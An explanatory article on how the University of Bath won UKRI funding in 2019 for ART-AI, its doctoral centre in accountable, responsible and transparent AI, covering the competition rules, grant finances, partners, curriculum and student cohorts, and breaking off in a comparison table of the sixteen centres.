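# The founding of ART-AI, Bath's doctoral centre in accountable, responsible and transparent AI

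## How the competition for AI doctoral centres worked

ART-AI, short for "accountable, responsible and transparent AI", is a centre at the University of Bath that trains PhD students in artificial intelligence and its effects on society. On 21 February 2019, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) announced it as one of sixteen winners of a national competition for AI doctoral centres. UKRI is the public body that brings together the UK's seven research councils, the innovation agency Innovate UK and the university funder Research England. One of the councils, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), ran the competition on UKRI's behalf, alongside a larger competition of its own.

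A Centre for Doctoral Training (CDT) is funded to admit PhD students in yearly cohorts and give each cohort shared training alongside individual research. The councils have other ways of paying for PhDs, and bidders for a CDT had to show why those would not be suitable. EPSRC's *CDT 2018 Call External Engagement* (2018), a set of slides for universities, describes the alternatives. A Doctoral Training Partnership is a block grant whose size depends on the research grants a university already holds, and the university decides how to divide it among subjects. Under Industrial CASE, a company chooses both the project and the university. Universities compete for CDTs in subjects where the council sees a national need, and each CDT student is funded for four years. CDTs and partnerships each accounted for about 45 per cent of EPSRC's doctoral training, and Industrial CASE for the remaining 10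 per cent.

In the call document for the second stage of the competition, EPSRC (2018) expected each centre to combine assessed taught courses with an original research project, and to draw on about 20 to 40 experienced supervisors. Students were to learn from one another within and across cohorts for the whole doctorate, not only the first year. Wanting more PhD students was not enough to justify a centre, and at EPSRC's *Centres for Doctoral Training Town Meeting* (2018), a briefing for applicants that June, staff pointed out that other schemes existed for universities with only that aim.

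### Why the government wanted AI centres

The policy behind the AI competition took shape during 2017. In January a government green paper on industrial strategy identified AI as a major opportunity for the UK, and in March ministers announced an independent review of how to build up the industry. According to a UK government press release (2017), the review was led by Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, and Jérôme Pesenti, then chief executive of the company BenevolentTech. They reported on 15 October. The UK government's *Recommendations of the review* (2017) included a proposal that government and universities create at least 200 additional PhD places in AI at leading universities, with the number to grow each year.

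The Industrial Strategy white paper then made "AI and data" one of four Grand Challenges, alongside clean growth, the future of mobility and the ageing society. The UK government's *AI Sector Deal*, an agreement with industry, followed. It included funding and a commitment to build towards 200 extra doctoral studentships a year by 2020–21 (each covering one student's tuition fees, living stipend and research allowance) and to have at least 1,000 government-supported PhD places at any one time by 2025.

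The deal's evidence of a skills shortage was patchy. PhD-level enrolments in AI had almost doubled between 2013 and 2015, but only to just under 400. One unnamed institution had turned down 13 viable candidates for every master's place, which is better evidence of student demand for AI courses than of a shortage of workers with doctorates.

The government routed the AI studentships through an existing EPSRC call rather than a new scheme, with £100 million of public money and an estimated £60 million from industry. EPSRC had opened the call on 17 January 2018 for 90 to 120 centres across engineering and the physical sciences. In its March slides, EPSRC set out a plan to recruit 150 AI students in 2019/20 and 200 in each of the next four years, 950 in all, across 10 to 20 centres. As a stopgap, each research council received a few AI studentships to start in October 2018. The Economic and Social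 Research Council (ESRC), which funds social science, had seven to give out, according to its *Competition for Studentships in Artificial Intelligence* (2018).

### What counted as an AI centre

The AI competition opened on 5 February 2018. UKRI (2018) wrote of "around 15" centres in its call, while Bournemouth University (2018) told its staff 10 to 20, a range EPSRC also used. UKRI wanted bids from all seven councils' fields, from the arts and humanities to medicine, and encouraged different disciplines to design centres together.

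At least half of an AI centre's work had to be relevant to AI. EPSRC's own competition required at least half of the training to fall within engineering and the physical sciences. UKRI's call text applied the same condition to AI bidders, except for proposals that mainly addressed a new priority area, "Applications and Implications of Artificial Intelligence". By the June town meeting, EPSRC was describing the rule more loosely, saying that an AI centre could fall within the remit of any council or combination of councils and needed no engineering or physical science content. Under either wording, a university could build a centre around the uses and consequences of AI and give half or more of the training to disciplines outside engineering and the physical sciences.

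For its own call, EPSRC had drawn up thirty priority areas, subjects in which it particularly wanted centres. The AI money was aimed mainly at one of these, "Enabling Intelligence", and at a new priority, "Applications and Implications", whose themes UKRI listed in an annex to its guidance for applicants. ESRC told its researchers that several of those themes "speak directly to the social sciences".

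Bath probably applied under the new priority. When it won, the university promised in its *Bath trains new generation of leaders in accountable responsible and transparent AI* to train people in the "applications and implications of AI across domains from engineering to public policy", which is almost the priority's title. The similarity is only suggestive, because UKRI had used the same pair of words to describe the AI call as a whole. UKRI's *How we work in artificial intelligence* lists each winning centre's title, leader and university, but not the priority it had bid under.

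### From outline to award

The two competitions started a few weeks apart but followed the same timetable from July. EPSRC published the dates in its slides and the final counts in a newsletter to its reviewers (EPSRC, 2019).

| Stage | AI centres | EPSRC's own centres |
|---|---|---|
| Call opened | 5 February 2018 | 17 January 2018 |
| Outline proposals due | 28 March 2018 | 13 March 2018 |
| Outline panels | week of 14 May | week of 23 April |
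| Invited to the second stage | 37 | 200 |
| Full proposals due | 31 July 2018 | 31 July 2018 |
| Full proposals received | 37 | 198 |
| Interviews | week of 5 November, 4 panels | week of 5 November, 19 panels |
| Centres funded | 16 | 75 |

AI applicants had just over seven weeks to produce a short outline, which in EPSRC's competition consisted largely of a four-page case. Panels judged it on the national need for cohort-based training in the subject, the centre's vision and leadership, and the quality of the research environment. EPSRC described the panels as "rigorous" and gave almost no applicant individual feedback. It announced that 37 AI bids had gone through but not how many had been submitted, so the success rate at this first stage is unknown. The University of Bath, in notes for staff considering a bid in the next round, put the success rate for outlines in the parallel competition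 at 58 per cent. At that rate there would have been about 64 AI outlines, but there is no evidence that the AI panels were equally strict.

A full proposal took much more work. The case for support alone ran to fifteen pages, and applicants also had to submit an impact plan, an equality and diversity strategy, a justification of costs, and a signed letter from every university and outside partner. EPSRC had postponed the deadline for all applicants, including its own, because the AI money had arrived late. Before review, staff rejected any proposal that did not meet the minimum conditions, such as compulsory training in responsible innovation.

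Proposals then went to outside experts for written comment. Each applicant had to suggest five reviewers, at least three of them from abroad, and any research council with an interest in a bid could help choose its reviewers. Reviewers saw one proposal at a time and did not compare them. EPSRC warned applicants that a reviewer might come from another discipline and might not know the normal procedures in the applicant's field, for instance on research ethics. Applicants had to answer the comments by mid-October at the latest, and in EPSRC's own competition the reply could be up to two pages long.

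The AI proposals had their own interview panels of four or five members, some of whom specialised in doctoral training rather than a scientific topic. Each team could send three people. They gave no presentation, and only a few of the questions were technical. EPSRC told bidders in its own competition that interview performance would be the panel's main source of evidence, ahead of the paperwork.

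EPSRC had planned to make funding decisions in December 2018. The public announcement came on 21 February 2019, according to *University awarded an additional Centre for Doctoral Training in Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the University of Bristol, another of the winners. Times Higher Education's *UK government names 16 AI doctoral training centres* quotes Sir Mark Walport, UKRI's chief executive, as saying that day that the UK needed "a new generation of researchers, business leaders and entrepreneurs". UKRI still calls the centres its 2018 investment, and EPSRC (2021) lists them under its 2018 exercise, because the competition ran from call to interviews within that year. No centre's grant could begin before April 2019, and the first students arrived for the 2019/20 academic year.

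### How the panels judged

Both competitions used the same six criteria at the second stage, and EPSRC treated two of them as primary. Under "quality of the training approach", applicants had to show that their programme met a training need, that a cohort added something other PhD funding could not, and that they had the supervisors and facilities. Under "national importance", they had to show that the country needed the skills the centre would teach at doctoral level, that employers could absorb the graduates, and that the centre could lead its field.

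The secondary criteria covered how a centre would run. Panels looked for outside partners whose contributions improved the students' training. They also looked for an equality, diversity and inclusion strategy that was aimed at the problems of the centre's own field and included ways to measure progress. For management and governance, they wanted a team able to handle a large grant and a source of advice independent of both the university and its partners. The last criterion was value for money.

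The weights come from guidance that EPSRC wrote for its interview panels and that UKRI released under freedom of information law (UKRI, *Freedom of Information request*, 2019). Each primary criterion carried up to 20 points and each secondary one up to 10, so the two primary criteria made up half of the possible 80. Panel members chose from a scale of verbal descriptions, from "full coverage" down to "inappropriate", and EPSRC staff converted their choices into points. The guidance was not addressed to the AI panels, but it described the assessment process of the two calls as "fully integrated", so the AI panels very probably scored in the same way.

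Each panel used the scores to rank the proposals, then divided the list into bands. Band A was for proposals that fully met every criterion or fell slightly short on only one. Band B was for very good proposals with minor issues in one or two criteria. Band C was for good proposals with minor issues in several criteria or a major issue in one, and band D was for those the panel thought inadequate. The panel chairs then met to check that the panels had applied the bands consistently, a step the councils call tensioning, and could move proposals between bands. The AI competition had its own tensioning meeting and decision meeting.

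Some companies and public bodies supported many bids, and a panel could easily mistake a small cash offer for weak interest. EPSRC therefore asked every non-academic partner named on ten or more applications across both competitions to sort them into up to three tiers of priority. A member of staff told the panel which tier a bid was in, but applicants never learned this. Panels were not to mark a bid down for lacking a tier.

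### The odds, and what a win shows

Of the 37 AI proposals that reached the second stage, 16 (43 per cent) won funding, compared with 75 of 198 (38 per cent) in EPSRC's own competition. The gap is small, since EPSRC's rate would have produced 14 AI centres instead of 16. The competitions differed more clearly in how their results compared with their plans. The 16 AI centres were well within the intended 10 to 20, whereas EPSRC funded 75 centres of its own after hoping for at least 90.

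A place among the sixteen does not show how highly a panel rated the bid. EPSRC had told applicants in June that, besides the assessment, the funders would consider how well the winners together covered disciplines and priorities. For example, one of EPSRC's own panels interviewed eleven teams and put two in band A, five in band B, and two each in C and D. Both A proposals won, as did one of the five Bs, although UKRI regarded all the proposals within a band as equal in quality. The other four Bs and all the proposals in the lower bands got nothing. UKRI released these bands without names and refused to release the reviewers' scores.

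ART-AI may have been the best proposal its panel saw, or one of several good ones that the funders preferred because it covered topics the others did not. EPSRC's confidentiality terms for its own competition allowed it to publish a winning proposal's summary, institution, partners and named investigators, but kept the rest of the application and all assessment material private. If the AI competition followed the same terms, the reviewers' comments on Bath's proposal, the university's reply and the panel's banding are confidential.

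Nobody could enter the competition halfway, so Bath must have submitted an outline by 28 March 2018, been among the 37 selected in June, sent in a full proposal by the end of July and faced a panel in November. EPSRC barred its own applicants from making substantive changes between the outline and the full proposal. If the same rule applied to the AI bids, Bath had settled the basic design of ART-AI within two months of the call's opening.

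It is hard to say how the bid compared with Bath's others that year. The University of Bath later reported that 85 per cent of its outlines went through in 2018 and 33 per cent of its full proposals won. Those rates would make Bath unusually strong at the first stage and slightly below average at the second. But Bath compared them with national rates from EPSRC's own competition, so its percentages may not include ART-AI.

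## How Bath presented its proposal

Bath made its public case for ART-AI in an announcement on 21 February 2019, in adverts for students over the following weeks and on the centre's website. The university wrote these for journalists, applicants and companies after UKRI had made its decision, so they are only a guide to what Bath probably told the panel in its bid.

In its announcement, the University of Bath (2019) argued that AI was affecting so many fields that the people who decide whether, when and how to use it needed training in the technology and in its uses and consequences. Eamonn O'Neill, head of the computer science department and director of the new centre, added that ethics mattered more as machines became able to "inform, augment and even replace human decision-making". He promised "a national and global lead on AI ethics".

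Bath based its case on a shortage of people, as a bid for a training centre had to. The announcement contains no example of an AI system that had gone wrong and no research problem for students to solve. Joanna Bryson, a Bath computer scientist who led the centre's outreach, later discussed its work in a video. The text beside the video in ART-AI's *Dr Joanna Bryson talks about the work of the new Centre* repeats the announcement almost word for word.

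### What the three words mean

The announcement does not define "accountable", "responsible" or "transparent", and uses the words only together, as a label. Prospects' course listing, *Accountable, Responsible and Transparent Artificial Intelligence*, gives seven research themes for the centre, including "transparency and intelligibility of AI". Accountability and responsibility are not on the list, although themes such as risk, policy-making and bias overlap with them.

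Virginia Dignum, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, had already grouped the three words under the acronym ART. In June 2017, more than seven months before the AI competition opened, the Delft Design for Values Institute (2017), which she directed, reported on a conference where she presented them. That September, Dignum (2017) defined them in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* as principles for designing AI systems. Accountability is the need to explain and justify decisions to users and anyone else the system deals with. Responsibility covers both the role of people and a system's capacity to answer for its decisions and identify errors. Transparency means that people can describe, inspect and reproduce how a system decides and learns, and it extends to the handling of data.

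If a bank's software rejects a loan application, transparency requires the bank to be able to show an auditor which data the software used and where they came from, and to rerun the application with the same result. Accountability requires it to give the applicant a justification, for instance that her debts are too high for her income, and to be ready to defend the limit it applied. Responsibility concerns who answers for a wrong refusal. The fault might lie with the credit agency that supplied an old record, the company that built the model or the manager who let it run without human review, and someone must be able to trace the error and correct it. A bank can do well on one of these and badly on the others. For example, it could publish all its code without giving the applicant a reason she can understand, or send her a clear reason for a decision that nobody on its staff has the power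 to reverse.

Dignum did not fully separate accountability from responsibility. In the journal article, she illustrated responsibility by asking who is to blame when a self-driving car hurts a pedestrian. In a shorter piece, ITU's *Bringing A.R.T. to A.I*, she used the same question to illustrate accountability, which she associated there with legal liability.

Bath's announcement does not credit Dignum, and her article does not mention Bath. The matching names do not prove that one came from the other, particularly since Bryson had helped write an earlier document with much the same ideas, the UK's Principles of Robotics. Fourteen authors drafted it in 2010 and put it online in 2011, and Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017) formally published it in *Principles of robotics*. The five principles, in a draft that co-author Alan Winfield posted on his blog, include the statement that "Humans,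 not robots, are responsible agents". They also say that a robot's "machine nature should be transparent", so that it does not deceive vulnerable users, and that it should be clear who is legally responsible for it. The principles do not use the word "accountable", but the last of these rules is close to what Dignum meant by liability.

The Principles place responsibility with people alone, while Dignum wanted AI systems themselves to reason about ethics and wrote that no system could be truly intelligent without understanding responsibility. In the loan case, people at the bank would be answerable under both views, but Dignum would also expect the software to help find its own mistakes. Bath did not specify in its announcement which view it meant by "responsible AI".

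### What Bath had to build on

Bath had been researching transparency for several years. One paper from the university, *Robot transparency, trust and utility* (2017), examines what the Principles' rule that robots should be transparent means in practice, and whether people can still find a transparent robot emotionally engaging. Another, *Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection* (2017), defines transparency as a mechanism that exposes a robot's decision-making. This definition is narrower than Dignum's, which also covered the governance of data. The paper also introduces software for watching and debugging a robot's decisions as it makes them.

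Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving robot transparency*, tested the idea on people who knew nothing about the robot they were shown. In one experiment, participants watched a video of a robot online. In another, participants observed a robot directly. In both, a simple live display of the workings of the robot's AI substantially improved their understanding of its behaviour. Unexpectedly, in one condition, people who understood the robot better were also more likely to believe that it was "thinking". The display made no difference to how intelligent they thought the robot was.

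Even with such help, people misunderstood a good deal. *Using other minds*, a Bath thesis on robot transparency, reports experiments that scored how accurately observers understood a robot, and none produced a score above 59 per cent. When the robot talked, people who watched it on video became much more confident that they understood it, and the thesis raises the possibility that talking robots deceive people more easily than silent ones. An animal-like body attracted closer attention and improved understanding, but also distracted people from the features meant to make the robot transparent.

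The loan applicant might likewise find a fluent explanation satisfying without learning much from it. A researcher would need experimental psychology as well as programming to find out whether she had understood it, which is a better argument for mixing disciplines than any in Bath's announcement.

The experiments dealt with robots and covered only one of the three qualities in the centre's name. Other Bath staff worked on problems closer to accountability. ART-AI's *Our Staff* describes the present team, but at least one member, Marina De Vos, was involved by March 2019, when she circulated an advert for the first students on O'Neill's behalf. She builds logical models of systems in which people and software must follow rules. These models can be used to detect breaches and to prove and explain how the whole system behaves. Her colleague Julian Padget moved into research on software agents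 and "virtual institutions" in the mid-1990s and now works on legal reasoning and the safety and transparency of AI.

O'Neill's field is the interaction between people and technology. He had led large joint projects, including Cityware, which involved Imperial College, University College London, Hewlett-Packard, Vodafone and Nokia. He had also coordinated a research programme on user interfaces with three other universities and more than a dozen organisations. The panel would judge the bid partly on management and partnerships, so this experience was relevant. The university had also run an EPSRC doctoral centre in digital entertainment, and Brent Kiernan, ART-AI's manager since its foundation, came from there.

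The robotics group did not stay together. Bryson soon took a professorship at the Hertie School in Berlin while keeping her post at Bath. ART-AI's current list of supervisors includes neither her nor her two co-authors on the robot experiment.

### "Specialists with perspectives"

O'Neill called the graduates he wanted "specialists with perspectives", people with expert knowledge of one field and enough knowledge of the others to work across them. Bath planned to recruit from three groups and had a different aim for each. AI specialists would deepen their technical knowledge, learn more about how people apply AI and take account of its ethical implications. Engineers would learn about AI and its applications, including its requirements and constraints. Social scientists and policy experts would learn enough about AI to assess its uses and effects and to advise companies, governments, regulators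 and the public. Bath mentioned ethics specifically only in its plan for AI specialists, but it wanted all students to work in mixed teams on real problems and to consider ethical concerns in that work.

The four-year programme combines a one-year Master of Research (MRes) with a PhD. According to ART-AI's current description, first-year teaching is divided between AI and computer science, engineering and technology, and the humanities and social sciences. Students take specialist courses in their "home discipline" and introductory courses in the other two. An engineer, for example, might take a specialist course in system modelling and introductory courses in machine learning and in AI as a social and political practice.

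All students also take four compulsory units: one on humans and intelligent machines, an "AI challenge", and two that prepare them for interdisciplinary research and for writing a thesis plan. They need an overall mark of 60 per cent to go on to the research phase. The details may have changed since 2019, but the division between a home discipline and two others fits the three groups in the announcement.

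Applicants for the first cohort needed an upper second-class degree or a master's in computer science, engineering, social sciences, policy research or psychology, according to the Association for Logic Programming's *PhD positions in Bath (UK)*, the advert that De Vos circulated. They also needed either a university-level mathematics course or at least a B in A-level mathematics, an exam that pupils in England usually take at 18. The mathematics requirement meant that social scientists who were admitted could follow some of the technical teaching, but it must also have excluded many others. The centre did not require computer scientists to have studied any social science.

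Individual projects could have stricter entry requirements than the centre itself. FindAPhD's *Accountable and Transparent Human-Like AI* advertised a project with Bryson, open to the first cohort, on ways to make AI systems transparent in homes and workplaces. Its examples included hospital robots, spoken dialogue systems and computer game characters. Bryson wanted candidates with programming experience and a strong background in mathematics, and they had to apply through the university's PhD in computer science. A policy graduate could meet the centre's general conditions and still have little chance of a place on a project like this.

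### The partners

The announcement listed more than 30 partners, including the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, the Church of England, the aerospace company Rolls-Royce, the engineering simulation specialist CFMS, and unnamed universities around the world. The names suited the message about breadth. The FCA regulates consumer lending, so a refused loan would fall within its remit, while Rolls-Royce had reason to care about the safety of AI in engineering.

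Bath did not announce what each partner would contribute, but two companies described their own contributions. The software supplier Civica offered internships of three to twelve months in which students would work on problems related to their research, according to BusinessCloud's *Digital solutions firm to train AI university students* (2019). BMT (2019), a maritime engineering consultancy, offered its expertise in AI. Its head of technology, Simon Luck, also saw a chance to develop the company's "pipeline of AI capabilities". In a project advert, Bryson raised the possibility of unofficial first-year work with the insurer AXA, which owned many small humanoid robots.

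As part of the Church's contribution, Malcolm Brown, its director of mission and public affairs, gave at least two talks on ethics for ART-AI, which lists them beside its first annual report. The centre later scheduled a two-day event on AI, ethics and faith for November 2026 at Lambeth Palace, the Archbishop of Canterbury's London residence.

Under the competition rules, EPSRC accepted a partner's letter only if it described a tangible contribution to the centre and the benefit to students. It refused letters of general support and letters that only confirmed a seat on an advisory board. If Bath entered the FCA, Rolls-Royce or CFMS as formal partners in July 2018, they must therefore have promised something specific. The announcement does not show whether they were formal partners then or joined later or less formally.

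ART-AI's *Become a Partner* describes the usual forms of cooperation: joint research, internships, short placements, training and talks. Partners' problems can also become case studies in the taught courses. A small company can give a student a project it lacks the staff to do, and a larger one can explore an idea it is not ready to invest in. These arrangements are better suited to research on improving a partner's AI than to research on whether the partner should use AI at all, although Bath had promised graduates who could judge both.

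### How distinctive the framing was

Every centre in the competition had to provide training in responsible innovation or face rejection, so ethics alone did not set Bath's bid apart. The funders used the term to mean considering the social, ethical, economic and environmental effects of research while doing it. EPSRC told applicants that responsible innovation was "not just about ethics". It let each centre decide how much training to provide, and included one-day workshops among its examples of what a grant could pay for.

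A centre could therefore meet the requirement by adding a little to a technical programme, and many could reasonably do more without changing their subject. One doctoral centre at Edinburgh has a compulsory second-year course of case studies in AI ethics, supported by seminars and workshops, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Responsible Research and Innovation*. Bristol also promised to train people in "responsible" AI, but the University of Bristol's *About the Centre* says it draws students from computer science, mathematics and related fields. Bath made the effects of AI the subject of its centre. Its students could write a whole thesis on how to explain or regulate an automated decision, and it sought social scientists to do this.

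The vocabulary has since become more common. UKRI (2023) listed SAINTS, a centre for the safety of autonomous AI systems, among the proposals that passed the first stage of the next round of AI centres. The SAINTS summary refers to "responsible and trustworthy" AI and includes a promise to promote transparency and help hold to account people who hide behind a system's complexity.

Bath's breadth also carried a risk. EPSRC warned applicants not to describe the disciplines in their training and projects without the research challenges, because this affected how novel reviewers found a proposal. Bath's announcement does this, which matters little in a press release but would have mattered in the fifteen-page case for support. The topics on ART-AI's website range from machine learning and robot safety to public policy and emotion in human–machine interaction. With a planned intake of as few as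 ten students a year, each topic might have only one or two people in a cohort. Students could learn about other fields from their classmates, but few classmates could help them with the technical details of their own.

The published theses give no sign that technical work suffered. In 2025, according to the University of Bath, one ART-AI student completed a doctorate on screening microscope images for malaria, and another on algorithms for "max-min fairness", which aims to make the worst result for any group as good as possible. Both theses are specialised, and both students had supervisors from outside computer science (a policy researcher for the malaria project, and specialists in politics and policy for the fairness project). This is close to "specialists with perspectives" in practice, though two theses are a small sample.

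More recent projects suggest a different weakness: ART-AI has found it harder to keep accountability and responsibility central to its students' research than to maintain its technical depth. The 2025 cohort's topics listed in ART-AI's *Our Students* include reinforcement learning (in which software learns by trial and error), hand-gesture recognition, brain–computer interfaces and cheaper ways to train large models. Many of these would fit easily into a purely technical centre. The cohort is weak evidence about the 2019 plan, because it started after the five intakes that Bath originally advertised. The centre's researchers also still publish on policy, including a 2026 article on American AI governance and labour.

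## What the grant paid for

Bath's grant came from a programme for which UKRI provided £100 million to train about 1,000 students at the sixteen centres. Universities added £23 million and outside partners £78 million "in cash or in-kind contributions", as the University of Bath put it. The partners contributed £18 million more than the government had estimated in the AI Sector Deal, and the number of students was slightly above the 950 EPSRC (2018) had planned.

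The three sums come to £201 million, but the centres had less than that to spend because some of the partners' contributions were in kind. A contribution in kind is something the partner would have been paying for anyway, such as existing equipment it lends or the time of staff already on its payroll. Bath's announcement gives a single figure for cash and in-kind contributions together. Times Higher Education left out the distinction when it reported the announcement, and wrote that companies including Amazon, Google and Microsoft were contributing £78 million.

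On the same day, ministers announced a wider AI skills package with up to £110 million of government money, according to FE News' *Next generation of artificial intelligence talent to be trained at UK universities*, a reprint of the government's press release. Most of this went to the centres. Another £8.5 million was for five fellowships with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, according to IT Pro's *UK universities receive £110m to fund AI Masters and PhD courses*. IT Pro's headline is misleading because the government expected companies to fund the 200 new master's places.

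Ministers presented the same money again that autumn. On 24 October, Morgan (2019) reported in *UK names 14 AI doctoral training centres in £370 million PhD plan* that £370 million would create 2,700 new PhD places. This combined the £201 million for AI with £170 million for the biosciences, so more than half of it dated from February. Morgan wrote that the government had now confirmed the host universities, but UKRI had named them eight months earlier, and Bath's first students had already arrived. The "14" in the headline is the number of universities, two of which had two centres each.

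### Studentships and running costs

Each centre had to support at least 50 students over five yearly intakes, but UKRI would pay the studentship costs of no more than 40. At least 20 per cent of studentship costs had to come from elsewhere, usually the university or its partners. EPSRC staff told applicants at the June 2018 town meeting that these conditions applied to both competitions. In the call document for its own competition, EPSRC also required universities to underwrite the minimum outside contribution, so if a company withdrew, the university would have to find the money. AI applicants had a separate call document, but its detailed rules were probably much the same.

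The grant covered the cost of up to 40 full studentships. A centre could spread this money over more than 40 students, but UKRI had to pay at least half the cost of each student it funded. A centre with 60 students could use the grant to pay for 40 in full and find other funders for the remaining 20, or to pay for 20 in full and half the costs of the other 40. A company might also cover a student's fees and research allowance while UKRI paid the stipend.

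An ART-AI studentship in 2019/20 paid tuition fees at the UK and EU rate, a stipend of £15,009 a year and £1,000 a year for training support, for up to four years, according to the FindAPhD advert for Bryson's project. Overseas students were harder to fund. EPSRC let a university offer up to 10 per cent of its new studentships each year to people who did not meet UKRI's residency rules, but the university could not charge those students the difference between home and international fees.

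A centre's running costs came under a separate heading. Bidders could ask for a manager's salary, a share of the director's time, and the cost of developing and teaching courses for a whole cohort. The centre could also charge a summer school to running costs if the whole cohort went, but if one student went because it suited her project, the cost came out of her research allowance. Tuition fees were supposed to cover courses the university already taught. At Bath, an existing machine learning course would fall under fees, while a new unit written for ART-AI could count as a running cost.

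New centres could also claim start-up costs in their first year. EPSRC did not let bidders request equipment worth £10,000 or more, or charge for the time academics spent supervising students. It told them to leave the university's buildings and general overheads out of the cost table. A centre's grant is therefore well below the full cost of its doctorates.

EPSRC planned to pay running costs in equal amounts throughout the grant and to vary studentship payments with student numbers. With five cohorts of 12, a centre would have 12 students in its first year, 48 in its fourth and fifth, and 12 again in its eighth. EPSRC also wanted yearly financial reports and planned to review each centre once its third cohort had started. If the review went badly, EPSRC could withhold money for new students.

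### Bath's £6.9 million

O'Neill wrote in the centre's first annual report that ART-AI began in April 2019 with a UKRI grant of £6.9 million, a rounded figure. The University of Bath's *Shaping the future of AI* gives the grant's reference number as EP/S023437/1, and UKRI keeps the official record in Gateway to Research, its public database of awards. Bath received slightly more than an equal share of the £100 million, which would have been £6.25 million.

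Bath promised to train at least 60 students, close to the average of about 62 per centre (1,000 students across sixteen centres). EPSRC had told applicants to include in their cost tables every UK-based student they wanted to support, not only the required 50. If Bath entered 60, UKRI could pay for the equivalent of 40, and at least a third of the studentship costs had to come from elsewhere. With 50 students, the outside share would have been a fifth.

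At EPSRC's minimum rates for 2018/19, four years of stipend came to £59,108 and four years of fees to £17,040. With the £4,000 that ART-AI offered for training support, a studentship would have cost roughly £80,000. Forty of them would have cost UKRI about £3.2 million, and the other 20 would have cost Bath and its partners about £1.6 million.

That leaves more than half of the £6.9 million unaccounted for. Inflation explains some of the gap, because UKRI added an allowance for rising costs to successful bids. If costs rose by 3 per cent a year, the 40 studentships would come to about £3.7 million over the life of the grant. Most of the remaining £3.2 million probably went on running the centre, although Bath may also have budgeted for stipends or research allowances above the minimum. Bath's cost table, which had one line that only AI applicants could fill in, is not public.

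The split was probably typical of the sixteen centres. At the minimum rates, stipends and fees for 40 students at each centre would have cost just under £49 million, about half of what UKRI spent on the programme, so a large part of the money was for shared training and staff.

The grant came to £115,000 for each of the 60 planned students. This is more than the value of a studentship because it includes the cost of running the centre. It also excludes whatever the university and its partners paid. On the minimum figures, UKRI contributed about £53,000 per planned student to studentships.

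### No room at the end

UKRI fixed the length of each grant at 102 months. Five cohorts, starting a year apart and each studying for four years, together need eight years, and the other six months were for setting up and closing down. A grant that began in April 2019 would therefore end on 30 September 2027. The University of Bristol lists the same start and end dates for another doctoral centre.

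The fifth cohort arrived at Bath for a welcome week on 25–29 September 2023 (ART-AI, 2023). Its four years therefore end in the same week as the grant. EPSRC had warned applicants that an April start left "no wiggle room" for the last cohort. If Bath had waited until October 2019, the latest date allowed, it would have had six more months at the end, but the first students would have arrived before the money. EPSRC was willing to extend a grant for part-time students, but only to cover their studentship costs, and it would not extend one just so that a centre could use up unspent money.

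### Who came, and who finished

Bath had little time to recruit its first cohort. *Multiple PhD Positions in Accountable, Responsible and Transparent AI, University of Bath*, an advert on the website of the ILLC, a research institute in Amsterdam, gave a deadline of 1 April 2019, less than six weeks after UKRI announced the centre. Bath offered at least ten fully funded studentships a year for five years, enough to meet the required minimum of 50 students, but it needed an average of 12 a year to reach 60.

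The numbers below combine the student list on the website of ART-AI with figures from its annual reports and its announcements of completed doctorates.

| Entry year | Students on ART-AI's list | Number in annual reports | Doctorates announced by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 2020 | 14 | – | 7 |
| 2021 | 16 | 18 | 4 |
| 2022 | 8 | – | 0 |
| 2023 | 13 | – | 0 |
| Total | 61 | – | 19 |

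Bath met its target. The list includes graduates but seems to leave out some students who withdrew or moved elsewhere, since ART-AI reported 18 students in the 2021 cohort and only 16 are listed. With those two added, at least 63 people joined in the five years. The list has ten names for the first cohort, but ART-AI's report for 2021–22 counted nine students, six of whom had already been on placement despite the pandemic. A student who was on leave that year or changed cohort would explain the difference.

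The intake varied from year to year. More than 250 people applied for the 18 places in 2021, about 14 for each place. The number of applications is better evidence of demand than of the students' quality, though O'Neill concluded that they were "the best of the best". The list shows only eight students in the next cohort, fewer than the ten a year that EPSRC expected. Bath may have been running short of studentships, since it had recruited about 42 students in three years and needed only 18 more to reach 60, or nine in each of the last two cohorts.

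EPSRC expected centres to plan projects so that students could submit their theses within the funded period, which ended in September 2023 for the first cohort. According to ART-AI, the first submissions came during 2023–24, so most or all of that cohort probably needed more than four years. The pandemic had begun halfway through their first year, and late submission is common in PhDs. But any students in the fifth cohort who run late will still be writing after the grant has ended.

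The first graduate was Elsa Zhong, who studied how social influence affects decisions in teams of people and AI systems. ART-AI announced seven more doctorates in about spring 2025 and another eleven around the middle of 2026. By then, eight of the ten listed members of the first cohort and half of the second had finished. The centre has since published its annual report for 2025–26, according to ART-AI's *News & Insights*. Students who entered in 2022 did not reach the end of their four years until September 2026, so their absence from the announcements does not indicate a problem.

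Judging by their titles, eight of the nineteen theses deal directly with explaining AI, making it fair, aligning it with human values, governing it, or understanding how it affects people who work with it. They include Catriona Gray's on knowledge, value and risk in AI governance and Dan Beechey's on explaining decisions in reinforcement learning. Most of the other eleven apply machine learning to a problem in engineering or medicine, such as finding unexploded bombs with sonar or controlling artificial arms.

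Project titles don't always show which of the centre's themes the work covers. Jack R. Saunders worked on realistic facial animation, but according to ART-AI he also explored the ethics of reconstructing real faces, including the risk of deepfakes. Even so, projects in the first three intakes already leaned technical, as those of the 2025 cohort do.

In its 2022–23 report, ART-AI described the 2023 entrants as the last of five cohorts funded by UKRI, and a year later it called them "our final cohort". Yet its student list includes six people who started in 2024 and seven who started in 2025, without naming their funders. The original grant is unlikely to be their main source of funding, because EPSRC's *2018 CDT Exercise* (2021) limits the grant to students who started between 2019/20 and 2023/24, and the grant will end before either group has completed four years. The university, its partners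 or other research grants could be paying instead. EPSRC had asked centres to open their training to students with other funding, so the newer entrants may be using courses that UKRI paid Bath to develop.

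## How ART-AI compared with the other fifteen centres

The sixteen AI centres had little in common apart from their funding rules. Four worked on health and biomedicine, two on the environment, and two on language and speech. The other eight had subjects as different as music and nano-electronic devices.

The table takes lead universities from EPSRC and directors from UKRI's list, except at King's College London, where Michael Luck was the first director and Elizabeth Black later took over. UKRI last updated its list in April 2024. Cambridge and Edinburgh also changed directors, so the table may name a successor there. Student numbers come from the universities, and every centre had to support at least 50 students. The last column shows whether a university had a bid in the same field shortlisted in UKRI's next AI competition, in 2023.

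| Group | University | Subject | Director | Planned students | Follow-on bid in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Edinburgh | Biomedical AI | Ian Simpson | – | Won |
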